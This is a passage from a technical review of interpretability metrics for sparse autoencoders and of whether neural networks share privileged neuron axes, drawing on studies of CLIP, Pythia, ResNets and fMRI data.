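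Researchers usually score the units of sparse autoencoders one at a time. Rotating the units would be a poor test of alignment between features and units, because top-k selection creates so many exact zeros that even an autoencoder with random weights would show a large rotation gap. Scoring single units also fits how people use autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people label and steer units individually.

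### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score for units that respond to images. The score is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another.

The calculation first rescales the unit's activations aₙ over a large set of images so that they run from 0 to 1:

ãₙ = (aₙ − min a)/(max a − min a).

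A separate network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector called an embedding. The similarity sₙₘ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ.

Suppose a unit has activations of 4, 2 and 1 on images A, B and C, and 0 on all others. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the pairs AB, AC and BC have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and every other pair has a weight of 0. If their similarities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is (0.4 + 0.025 + 0.025)/0.875, or 0.51. The unweighted average of the three similarities is 0.37. The score is higher because the two images that activate the unit most are also the most alike.

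The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With 50,000 images, that formula would give a score below one billionth in this example, so it can't have produced the reported scores of up to 1.00. The version given here divides by the total weight, which matches the paper's description of a weighted average.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, people agreed with the score about 56% of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.5.

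### Autoencoder units against the original neurons

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of images, so the number of active units can vary from image to image around an average of k. Some were also Matryoshka autoencoders, in which each nested group of units learns to reconstruct CLIP's activations on its own.

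The table gives the results for Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP's last layer, with k = 20 and DINOv2 as the image encoder. The last column is an estimate for 50,000 images, the number in the benchmark that accompanies the paper.

| Units | Average score | Lowest | Highest | Average number of images per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons (768) | 0.0135 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Nearly all |
| Autoencoder, same width | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 1,300 |
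| 4 times as wide | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 320 |
| 16 times as wide | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.91 | 80 |
| 64 times as wide | 0.13 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 23 |

About 90% of the units in the autoencoder of the same width scored higher than the original neurons, so extra width isn't necessary for the improvement. The paper's headline comparison uses the highest score in each layer, which makes the difference look larger than the averages do. In layer 11, the units in the same-width autoencoder averaged only 0.05, although the best one scored 0.84.

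The highest score keeps rising with width, while the average falls beyond a fourfold width. Part of this may have little to do with features, because a wider layer gives more chances for an extreme score and each unit fires on fewer images. If a unit fires on just two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-duplicate photographs can give a score close to 1. Two very different photographs can give a negative score, which would explain why the lowest scores also become more extreme.

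Stricter sparsity raised the average from 0.07 with k = 50 to 0.19 with k = 10 and 0.37 with k = 1. But the autoencoder with k = 1 captured only 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations, compared with 75% for k = 50. (The caption gives a width of 16 times for this experiment, but the results for k = 20 match those reported elsewhere for the original width.)

### How much of the gain comes from zeros

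The original neurons differ from the autoencoder's units in more than their directions. They are coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or final output, where no activation function sets small values to zero. After rescaling, the least active image has an activation of 0 and most others are well above it, so nearly every pair of images contributes to the score.

Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 photographs of parrots and 0.3 on the other 49,950 images. Pairs of parrot photographs have an average similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have an average similarity of 0.0135. The parrot pairs make up about 0.001% of the total weight, so the neuron's score is 0.0135 to four decimal places. If a threshold sets every activation except those on the parrots to zero, the score rises to 0.9, even though the neuron's direction hasn't changed.

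The scores of the original neurons fit this explanation. Their standard deviation is only 0.0002 to 0.0004 in each layer, as one would expect if the score mostly reflected the average similarity of all images in the set. A neuron could be well aligned with a feature and still get this score. Kurtosis measured after a ReLU has the same weakness, since lowering a bias can raise it without moving any feature.

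The human study avoids some of this problem because people saw 16 images for every unit, however many images activated it. It included both original neurons and autoencoder units, and people agreed with the score more often as the difference in scores grew. Many autoencoder units therefore probably really are more coherent. But Pach and colleagues don't report the answers separately for original neurons, and because people saw only the top 16 images, the study doesn't test whether units are coherent at weaker activations.

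### Dependence on the image encoder

The baseline also depends on the encoder used to compare images. When Pach and colleagues switched from DINOv2 to a version of CLIP, the original neurons' average score rose from 0.0135 to 0.48, and the average for the same-width autoencoder in the table rose from 0.16 to 0.59. A score of 0.5 would therefore be far above the baseline with DINOv2 but close to it with CLIP.

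In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) traced such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions whatever the image contains. In their tests, the average similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. The models' MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order.

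Subtracting the average similarity s̄ and dividing by 1 − s̄ corrects for the baseline, so that unrelated images score 0 and identical ones score 1. On this scale, the same-width autoencoder scores 0.15 with DINOv2 and 0.21 with CLIP. The correction can't remove the encoder's other biases. A unit that detects rows of objects could score poorly if the encoder represents the objects but not their arrangement, and a unit that responds to several kinds of image could score well if the encoder gives them similar embeddings.

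### Overlap between sets of active units

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs no outside encoder. Their Tversky score, named after the psychologist whose model of similarity inspired it, compares images by which of the autoencoder's units they activate. A unit counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its own average over the training data. If Bₙ is the set of active units for image n, the similarity of two images is

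J(Bₙ, Bₘ) = |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / |Bₙ ∪ Bₘ|,

the number of units active on both divided by the number active on either. The unit's score is the average of J over pairs of images that activate it, using at most 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

Suppose the unit from the earlier example is unit 1, and that image A activates units {1, 2, 3, 4}, image B activates {1, 2, 3, 5} and image C activates {1, 6, 7, 8}. A and B share three of the five units that either activates. C shares only unit 1 with each of the other images, which is one of seven units for each pair. The score is the average over the three pairs, (3/5 + 1/7 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.30. Unit 1's activation strengths of 4, 2 and 1 don't affect the score once all three images pass the threshold.

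Replacing the encoder in this way makes the score depend on which features occur together. Filus and Pokuciński reason that a unit for birds' wings should often fire with units for beaks and feathers. But if a unit represents one feature that occurs independently of all others, two images that activate it may have only that unit in common. If each image has k active units, J is then 1/(2k − 1), or 0.05 for k = 10 and 0.008 for k = 64. A perfectly monosemantic unit can therefore score very low, while a group of units that always fire together could score close to 1 even if they respond to several unrelated things.

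The same calculation affects comparisons between sparsity levels. Filus and Pokuciński found higher Tversky scores for top-k autoencoders with k = 10 than for those with larger k. Some of that difference may arise because the scored unit is in both sets and makes up a larger fraction of a smaller set. Removing it from both sets would eliminate this effect.

The two scores agreed best when the encoder had little anisotropy. Their correlation across units was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Where the scores disagreed, the newer Tversky score was sometimes more accurate. For example, one DINOv3 unit whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of 0.05 but a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3.

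Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether a high average score predicted how easily one could remove a concept. They trained a classifier on an autoencoder's units, set the most important units for a class to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on that class. When they set four units to zero in each of 18 CLIP autoencoders, the correlation between the average score and the fall in accuracy was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. For BLIP2, the correlation was higher for the MonoSemanticity score (0.75) than for the Tversky score (0.62).

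These autoencoders differed in k, which could affect both quantities. When fewer units are active, each may carry more of the information about a class, so removing a few would do more damage. Comparing autoencoders with the same k would show whether the scores predict anything beyond the effect of k.

### Scores from a unit's own activations

The simplest scores use neither an encoder nor other units. One option is to measure how far an activation a lies from the unit's average, relative to its usual variation:

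D = (a − mean)²/variance.

If a unit has an activation of 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, D is (1 − p)/p whenever it fires. That is 99 for a unit that fires on 1% of inputs and 999 for one that fires on 0.1%. A large D therefore identifies rare, strong activations. But a unit that responds to two unrelated features, each present on a separate 0.5% of inputs, also has a D of 99, so D can't be used to tell how many features cause a unit to fire.

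Averaging D over all inputs doesn't help, because the result is 1 for every unit. Averaging D² gives the unit's kurtosis across inputs, so it has the same problems as kurtosis.

Another option is the variance itself, which is a²p(1 − p) for a unit that fires at strength a. This depends on scale as well as frequency, so doubling a unit's activations and halving its decoder vector quadruples the variance without changing the reconstruction. Dividing by the squared mean removes the scale but gives (1 − p)/p again. The r and cluster-energy scores used in toy networks avoid this problem only because the experimenter knows which feature or cluster produced each activation.

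Variance is more useful when it describes the inputs that activate a unit. To check their score, Filus and Pokuciński calculated how much the original network's activations varied among the images that activated each unit. Units with higher Tversky scores usually had less varied images, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.94. They recommend this check for detecting units that fire together without a common concept. However, the check reintroduces some dependence on an embedding because it measures variation in the original network's activation space.

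### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

A high score could also come from the data or the autoencoder rather than from what the original network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on language models with random weights.

The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each trained model with the version saved before training and with two versions whose weights were replaced by Gaussian noise matching the trained weights' mean and variance, one of which kept the trained token embeddings. A further control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

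All the autoencoders in the main experiment had k = 32 and 64 times as many units as the layer had dimensions. For each of 100 units per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the unit. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks showed where the unit fired. Heap and colleagues summarised the results as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, with 0.5 expected by chance.

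The curves for trained and random transformers were similar across model sizes and much closer to each other than to the curve for the noise control. The score also did not distinguish a poor autoencoder from better ones. In a one-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder with k = 4 and only twice as many units as dimensions reconstructed the activations much worse, but its units had similar interpretability scores.

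The examples suggest why random networks score so well. In one random transformer, a unit in layer 24 fired on the word "tasks", and in another, a unit in layer 12 fired on "trainers". Random weights don't erase the differences between words, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for each common word. Such a unit responds to one thing, so its high score is correct, but the score doesn't show that the network learned the feature during training.

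A random transformer still has word features in its activations, so it is not a featureless baseline for the sparsity mechanism. Top-k selection may have aligned those features with units. Scores fell in the noise control, which removes the consistent word features. Similar scores for trained and random networks are therefore evidence against using the measure to study learning, but not evidence that top-k selection fails to align features with units.

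Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained transformers from random ones with a different measure, the entropy of a unit's activation across tokens. A unit that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained transformers but stayed low in random ones. The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. But in the largest model, only the trained version had units with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, which are units that respond to many tokens for one describable reason.

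### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In the second, which they called soft-frozen, each decoder vector could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder.

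The table shows results for BatchTopK with about 160 active units per token, averaged over three runs. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative unit for a concept, where chance is 0.5. The editing score is higher when changing the units' values alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
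|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 units of each autoencoder and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each unit. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They concluded that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders, so current measures can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

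The results support a weaker conclusion. No single restricted version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The summary figures use the best restricted version for each measure. Across models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The soft-frozen version is also far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen decoder vector can align with a learned feature much more closely than a random vector would. The encoder, which determines when a unit fires, is also free to learn, so descriptions of the unit's activating text depend on the decoder only indirectly.

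The frozen encoder is a better null test for single-unit scores because each unit's activation depends on a random direction that training can't change. It serves roughly the same purpose as randomly rotating a layer of neurons. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder units had a description accuracy above 0.7, so the measure did distinguish learned directions from random ones. But 30% is a high false-positive rate if one treats an accuracy above 0.7 as proof that a unit represents a learned feature.

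An experiment with known features gives more direct evidence about the selection rule. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features present on average, and trained autoencoders with the same number of units as features. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, ordinary top-k selection recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 features, even though it explained about 67% of the variance and had the same average number of active units as top-k.

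Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict limit on active units for every input, which leaves training fewer alternative solutions. So a sparsity mechanism can align features with units almost perfectly, but the average number of active units isn't enough to predict whether it will do so. Top-k selection recovered fewer features when some were much rarer than others, though its 43% was still well above the 7% to 9% for three other methods. This advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where the restricted versions of top-k again came close to the fully trained autoencoder.

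### Matching how often units fire

Neither kind of null test fully separates a unit's direction from its firing frequency. The published comparison that comes closest is a small one on CLIP by Korznikov and colleagues. They selected units that fired on less than 0.1% of images, from both trained and random autoencoders, and inspected images from different parts of each unit's activation range. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The frequency limit makes the two groups more alike but doesn't match individual units, and the comparison relied on visual inspection.

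A stricter version would pair each autoencoder unit with an original neuron and a random direction, and set thresholds so that all three fire on the same number of images. If the autoencoder unit still had the highest MonoSemanticity score, zeros alone couldn't explain the difference. A random direction is a more demanding baseline than a random selection of images, because images that score high along any direction tend to have something in common.

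The same method could test whether stricter sparsity improves the units. One could discard the weaker activations of each unit in the k = 50 autoencoder until the unit fires as rarely as a typical unit in the k = 1 autoencoder. If the average score rose from 0.07 to nearly 0.37, the higher threshold would account for most of the difference. If the score stayed much lower, the units trained with k = 1 would have better directions as well. For language models, the comparison should also match the entropy across tokens, since a unit that fires on one word is easier to explain than one that responds to an idea that many different words can express.

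## Matching units across networks under rotation

Network Dissection depends on a list of labelled concepts, and the MonoSemanticity score depends on an image encoder. Researchers can avoid both by comparing two networks trained from different random weights. If training tends to arrive at the same neuron axes, a neuron in one network should resemble its closest counterpart in the other more than a randomly rotated unit does. If the axes are arbitrary, it should match no better.

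### Finding each unit's best partner

Both networks receive the same stimuli. For each target unit Yⱼ in one network, we find the unit in the other network, X, whose activations have the largest absolute correlation with it on a training set of stimuli. We then measure each pair's correlation on held-out stimuli, reversing its sign if it was negative on the training set, and average over all target units.

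The held-out stimuli matter because the search picks the best of many candidates. With 376 training sentences, the best of 768 unrelated units would reach a correlation of about 0.17 by chance, but its expected correlation on new sentences is zero.

This score favours wide networks, since more candidates make a good match easier to find. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains the units of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly. Their soft-matching score makes every unit count equally on both sides:

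s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρ(Xᵢ, Yⱼ),

where ρ is the correlation and P is a table of nonnegative weights whose rows each add up to 1/d_X and whose columns each add up to 1/d_Y. Each small network then scores 0.5 against the large one.

To test whether the matching depends on the neuron axes, we rotate X with the partial rotations Qᵅ that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet, then repeat the matching. Suppose two layers of 768 neurons represent the same 768 independent features, one per neuron. The score is 1 in the neuron basis and about 0.12 after a random rotation, so the rotation gap is about 0.88.

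The gap can be much smaller if the stimuli vary in only a few ways. If all the activations in X lay in a plane, the projections of 768 random axes onto that plane would be about 0.2 degrees apart, so some rotated unit would match almost any target in it. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

A large gap also doesn't prove that features lie on neurons. Two networks that multiply x and y as described earlier would match neuron for neuron, even though neither has a neuron for x or y alone.

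### Image classifiers

Khosla and Williams applied soft matching to ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The score was highest in the neuron basis and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with a different architecture, VGG16, and when they compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with those trained on CIFAR-100.

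They suggested that ReLU favours certain axes during training. But ReLU may also produce part of the gap without any training. In a wide layer with fairly simple inputs, some neuron in the other network will by chance have weights similar to a given neuron's, and its output will bend at nearly the same place. A rotated unit adds up many ReLU outputs, so it can't reproduce a single sharp bend. Measuring the gap between two untrained networks would control for this.

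In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones, matching neurons one to one to maximise the total correlation. At every width except the narrowest, two trained ResNet20s matched less well than two untrained ones. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the average correlation, which stayed far below 1. Brown and colleagues concluded that training does not lead to a unique basis.

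These results are consistent with those of Khosla and Williams, because networks can agree on their axes more than chance predicts and still be far from identical. Random networks compute simpler functions of the image, so their rotated units might also match well. Brown and colleagues compared the two pairs with each other rather than with rotated versions of themselves, so their result doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the gap.

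They also tested whether a network can work in any basis. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated the weighted inputs of its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error grew about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

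Zhou, Bau and colleagues could retrain AlexNet on rotated activations with almost no loss because they applied the rotation after the ReLU, where the next layer's weights can reverse it. Brown and colleagues rotated the inputs to the ReLU, which then cut off negative values along the wrong axes and destroyed information.

So the axes matter in a trained network, but different training runs can produce different ones. Early layers seem to influence which axes emerge. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch, the neurons of the two networks matched much better. This happened in both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

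### Brains and networks

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to several brain systems and to networks trained on images or sounds. Axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. Shared software or initial weights can't explain the agreement between brains and networks.

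They also reported that the observed axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. But even an untrained ReLU network has fewer active units in its neuron basis than after a rotation, so one would have to subtract the untrained network's reduction to measure what learning adds.

### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the best-partner score to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. The models included GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen transformers, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture.

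Pythia-160M was compared with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. Activations were averaged over the tokens in each of 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the neuron basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but their gap was about the same size as those of the other pairs.

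The gap is consistent but very small. A neuron explains about 7% of its partner's variance, compared with about 6% for a rotated unit. Averaging over tokens may hide some agreement, because a feature that is strong on one word has little effect on the average of a long sentence.

de Varda and colleagues next replaced the second network with fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences. Using the most reliable voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in the language network, they found correlations of 0.065 before rotation and 0.054 after it in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in another. All 12 models matched the brain less well after rotation in both. The low values partly reflect noisy recordings, since even these voxels had repeat reliabilities of only about 0.09 and 0.13.

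### The optimal rotation as a ceiling

Starting from the neuron basis, they also searched for the rotation with the highest matching score. Any such rotation can be written as Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S, so gradient descent can adjust S freely and Q remains a rotation. They used validation data to decide when to stop and computed the final score on stimuli that the search had not used, which avoids the inflated ceilings that a search for high kurtosis can produce. The search could still have stopped at a local optimum, so the true ceiling may be higher.

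The targets were other models, brain recordings and linguistic features. The table gives the results for the linguistic features. "Invented words" tests whether a made-up word has the right ending, and "word categories" tests pairs such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems".

| Feature | Rotation gap | Models with a positive gap | Score after optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
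| Invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The optimal rotation beat the neuron basis for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. The margin was smallest for the brain data. When de Varda and colleagues included all language voxels, the neuron basis was about a third of the way from the random rotations to the optimum. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

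The ceiling for features is weak evidence about whether a full set of axes could serve all features at once. With one yes-or-no target, the optimal rotation only has to turn one axis towards the direction that gives the best linear readout, so the score measures how well the model represents that feature linearly. Fitting one rotation to all 16 tasks gave nearly the same scores, but these tasks have only 23 targets in total and even the narrowest models have hundreds of dimensions, so there is ample room to give each target its own axis. Matching every unit of another model is a much more demanding test, and the optimum was far above the neuron basis there too.

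### Tokens that inflated the gap

de Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and including them inflated the results. Kaul and colleagues had found the most extreme kurtosis on first tokens as well.

This can happen when a rotation spreads an outlier over every unit. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation 30 times that of the others. In the neuron basis, it affects only one match. After a random rotation, it contributes on average about 54% of each unit's variance, so rotated units match ordinary targets poorly. The gap widens even though no ordinary feature has moved towards an axis. Standardising each coordinate before the rotation prevents this. de Varda and colleagues did standardise their units,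 but the inflation they saw suggests also checking the result without the extreme tokens.

The choice of score can also matter. When they matched units by signed instead of absolute correlation, the gap in one of the brain experiments became marginal. They traced this to the largest GPT-2 model, where all units in the late layers move in the same direction along one shared component. Rotation gives some units the opposite sign, which lets them match voxels that no original unit can.

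### Sparser readouts

A feature can be spread over several neurons and still be easier to read from the neuron basis than from rotated axes. To test this, de Varda and colleagues predicted each linguistic feature from the activations using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They then calculated the kurtosis of the weights across units. If ten of 768 units have weights of equal size, five positive and five negative, and the rest have zero weight, the kurtosis is about 77.

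Every unit was standardised before fitting. Otherwise, a unit with small activations would need a larger readout weight to have the same effect, and the kurtosis of the weights would partly reflect scale. In all 12 models, the readout weights had higher kurtosis in the neuron basis than after random rotations.

A readout can have raised kurtosis and still be fairly spread out across neurons. Weights that follow a Laplace distribution have a kurtosis of 6, twice the Gaussian value, yet the largest 10% of them account for only about 60% of the total squared weight, compared with 44% for Gaussian weights. The share held by the top units would show more clearly how few neurons a readout needs.

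### Growth during training

To find out when the gap appears, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of seeds at 29 points in the training of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average gap rose from 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) to 0.014 at the end. It grew at all five sizes, mostly after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

By contrast, the overall matching score in the four larger models peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then only partly recovered. The scores after random and optimal rotations followed the same pattern. Comparing trained and untrained networks on raw correlation, as Brown and colleagues did, can therefore make networks appear to be losing shared axes while the gap is growing.

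### Rotations between seeds that look random

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion from nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann fitted the rotation R that brings one seed's residual-stream activations closest to another's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's later-layer activations worse than a constant guess. With R applied, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

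McCann then compared R with uniformly random rotations. R's distance from the identity matrix (the root of the summed squared differences between entries) averaged 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32.00 that a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives. The angles of R's eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations. McCann concluded that the seeds' axes are uniform random samples.

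Neither test can detect shared axes, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If the neurons in a copy of a network are shuffled, every axis still has an exact match in the original, and R is a permutation matrix, which only reorders coordinates. A random permutation leaves one neuron in place on average, so its distance from the identity is about √(1,024 − 2) = 31.97. It also has only about seven cycles, so its eigenvalue angles are spread almost evenly, and the test McCann used would not detect the difference. The autoencoder would fail on the shuffled copy too, because it needs each neuron in a fixed position.

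One of McCann's checks allows for reordering. The nearest permutation to R was 29.6 away, and McCann attributed the drop from 32.0 to the large number of permutations to choose from. By a rough estimate, the nearest permutation to a random rotation would be about 29.8 away, even with sign flips allowed. If 20 of the 512 axes matched exactly and the rest were random, the distance would be about 29.1. A distance of 29.6 therefore rules out many exact matches, but there could still be a few exact matches or many faint ones. Simulating random rotations would show whether 29.6 is below chance, but McCann gives no such baseline for this check.

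Fitting R can also hide weak agreement. The fit minimises total squared error, so it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance and constrains R poorly in the others. McCann's results suggest that R captures broad geometry better than individual features. After rotation, the activations of single autoencoder units in two seeds had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

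Both sets of measurements can be right, because a gap of one or two hundredths in correlation is too small for McCann's tests to detect. de Varda and colleagues included pairs of 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. McCann's tests show that the axes of two seeds are close to randomly related, but they don't support the stronger claim that the axes are uniform random samples.

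### Why axes could converge without a penalty

None of these studies attributes the agreement to a sparsity penalty. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on task difficulty. It distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match except for a scale factor.

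Their theorem assumes weak alignment of the weighted inputs at two consecutive layers. A ReLU neuron's output has a crease where its weighted input is zero. The next layer's weighted inputs have the same crease if they depend on that neuron, because a linear map can't smooth it away. If the second network's neurons used axes rotated by 45 degrees, its creases would be elsewhere and the two networks could no longer be weakly aligned at the next layer, so the neurons must match. The same reasoning explains why Brown and colleagues could not use retraining to undo a rotation placed before the ReLU.

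The argument covers only used neurons, meaning those with data on both sides of their crease and an output that affects the next layer. If the architecture needs at least m used neurons to reach a given loss, and the layer has width d, then at least a fraction m/d of the axes must match. For example, if a task needs 300 used neurons in a layer of 512, at least 59% of the axes must match.

Nobody has a practical way to calculate m for a real task, and the bound is weak when a layer has many more neurons than it needs. Weak alignment at both layers is also a strong assumption, though Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions. They also prove that for sufficiently small networks and hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back to the earlier ones.

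The theorem doesn't cover the residual stream, which has no activation function. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate may get most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so inherit their preferences, perhaps because Adam updates each output weight separately. Measuring the gap in models trained with OrthoAdam, which removes Adam's bias toward the axes, would test whether Adam contributes.

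Some units in vision transformers also stand out even when the layer's output has no activation function. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used a small fraction of a model's units to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs. In some transformers, the original units predicted these responses much better than rotated units did, and as well as principal components. The effect was stronger when the same architecture was trained to match images with text, or trained without labels, than when it was trained to classify images. Some of these units may be outlier coordinates with very high variance, which would explain why they perform like principal components.

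### Training networks to agree or disagree

If shared axes help with a task, forcing a network away from them should lower its accuracy. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that either raised or lowered a layer's soft-matching score with a reference network. For every layer of both architectures, networks trained to raise the score were more accurate than those trained to lower it, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

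This result is consistent with the idea that some axes suit the ReLU better than others, but there is a simpler explanation. Soft matching depends on both what the units represent and how the axes are rotated, so training a network to match a good reference also teaches it useful features, and training it to differ discourages them. A better control would use a randomly rotated copy of the reference as the target. The copy contains the same information, so any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the axes.

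### What a sparsity penalty could add

In the autoencoder of Lecomte and colleagues, an L1 penalty causes all of the alignment between features and neurons. When two seeds each give the same one of the 256 features its own neuron, those neurons match perfectly. If one of the neurons also represents an unrelated feature with the opposite sign, their correlation is 0.71.

If chance determines which features share a neuron, the average score over the neurons in use is about 0.79 with 256 hidden neurons and 0.99 with 4,096. Different seeds pair up different features, so matching across seeds can detect incidental polysemanticity, which the per-feature alignment measure cannot. Matching would miss polysemantic neurons that recur in every seed.

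In a ReLU network or a language model, the gap is already positive without a penalty, so only an increase in the gap can be evidence that the penalty improves alignment. That increase may be hard to measure in vision networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, the neuron basis in the vision and hearing networks that Khosla and colleagues studied is much closer to the optimal rotation than in language models, which leaves less room for improvement.

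Lower biases could also hide an improvement. If the weighted inputs of two neurons are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, their ReLU outputs have a correlation of 0.43. Lowering both biases by one standard deviation reduces the output correlation to 0.31. A penalty that made neurons fire less often could therefore lower the matching score without changing any weights, whereas the same change in bias raises kurtosis. Measuring the weighted inputs instead of the outputs avoids the problem, as it does for kurtosis.

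None of these studies compares seeds trained with and without an activation penalty. The smallest such experiment needs four networks with equal loss, two seeds with the penalty and two without. It should measure the neurons the penalty acts on, since the gap that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream may not appear in MLP neurons.
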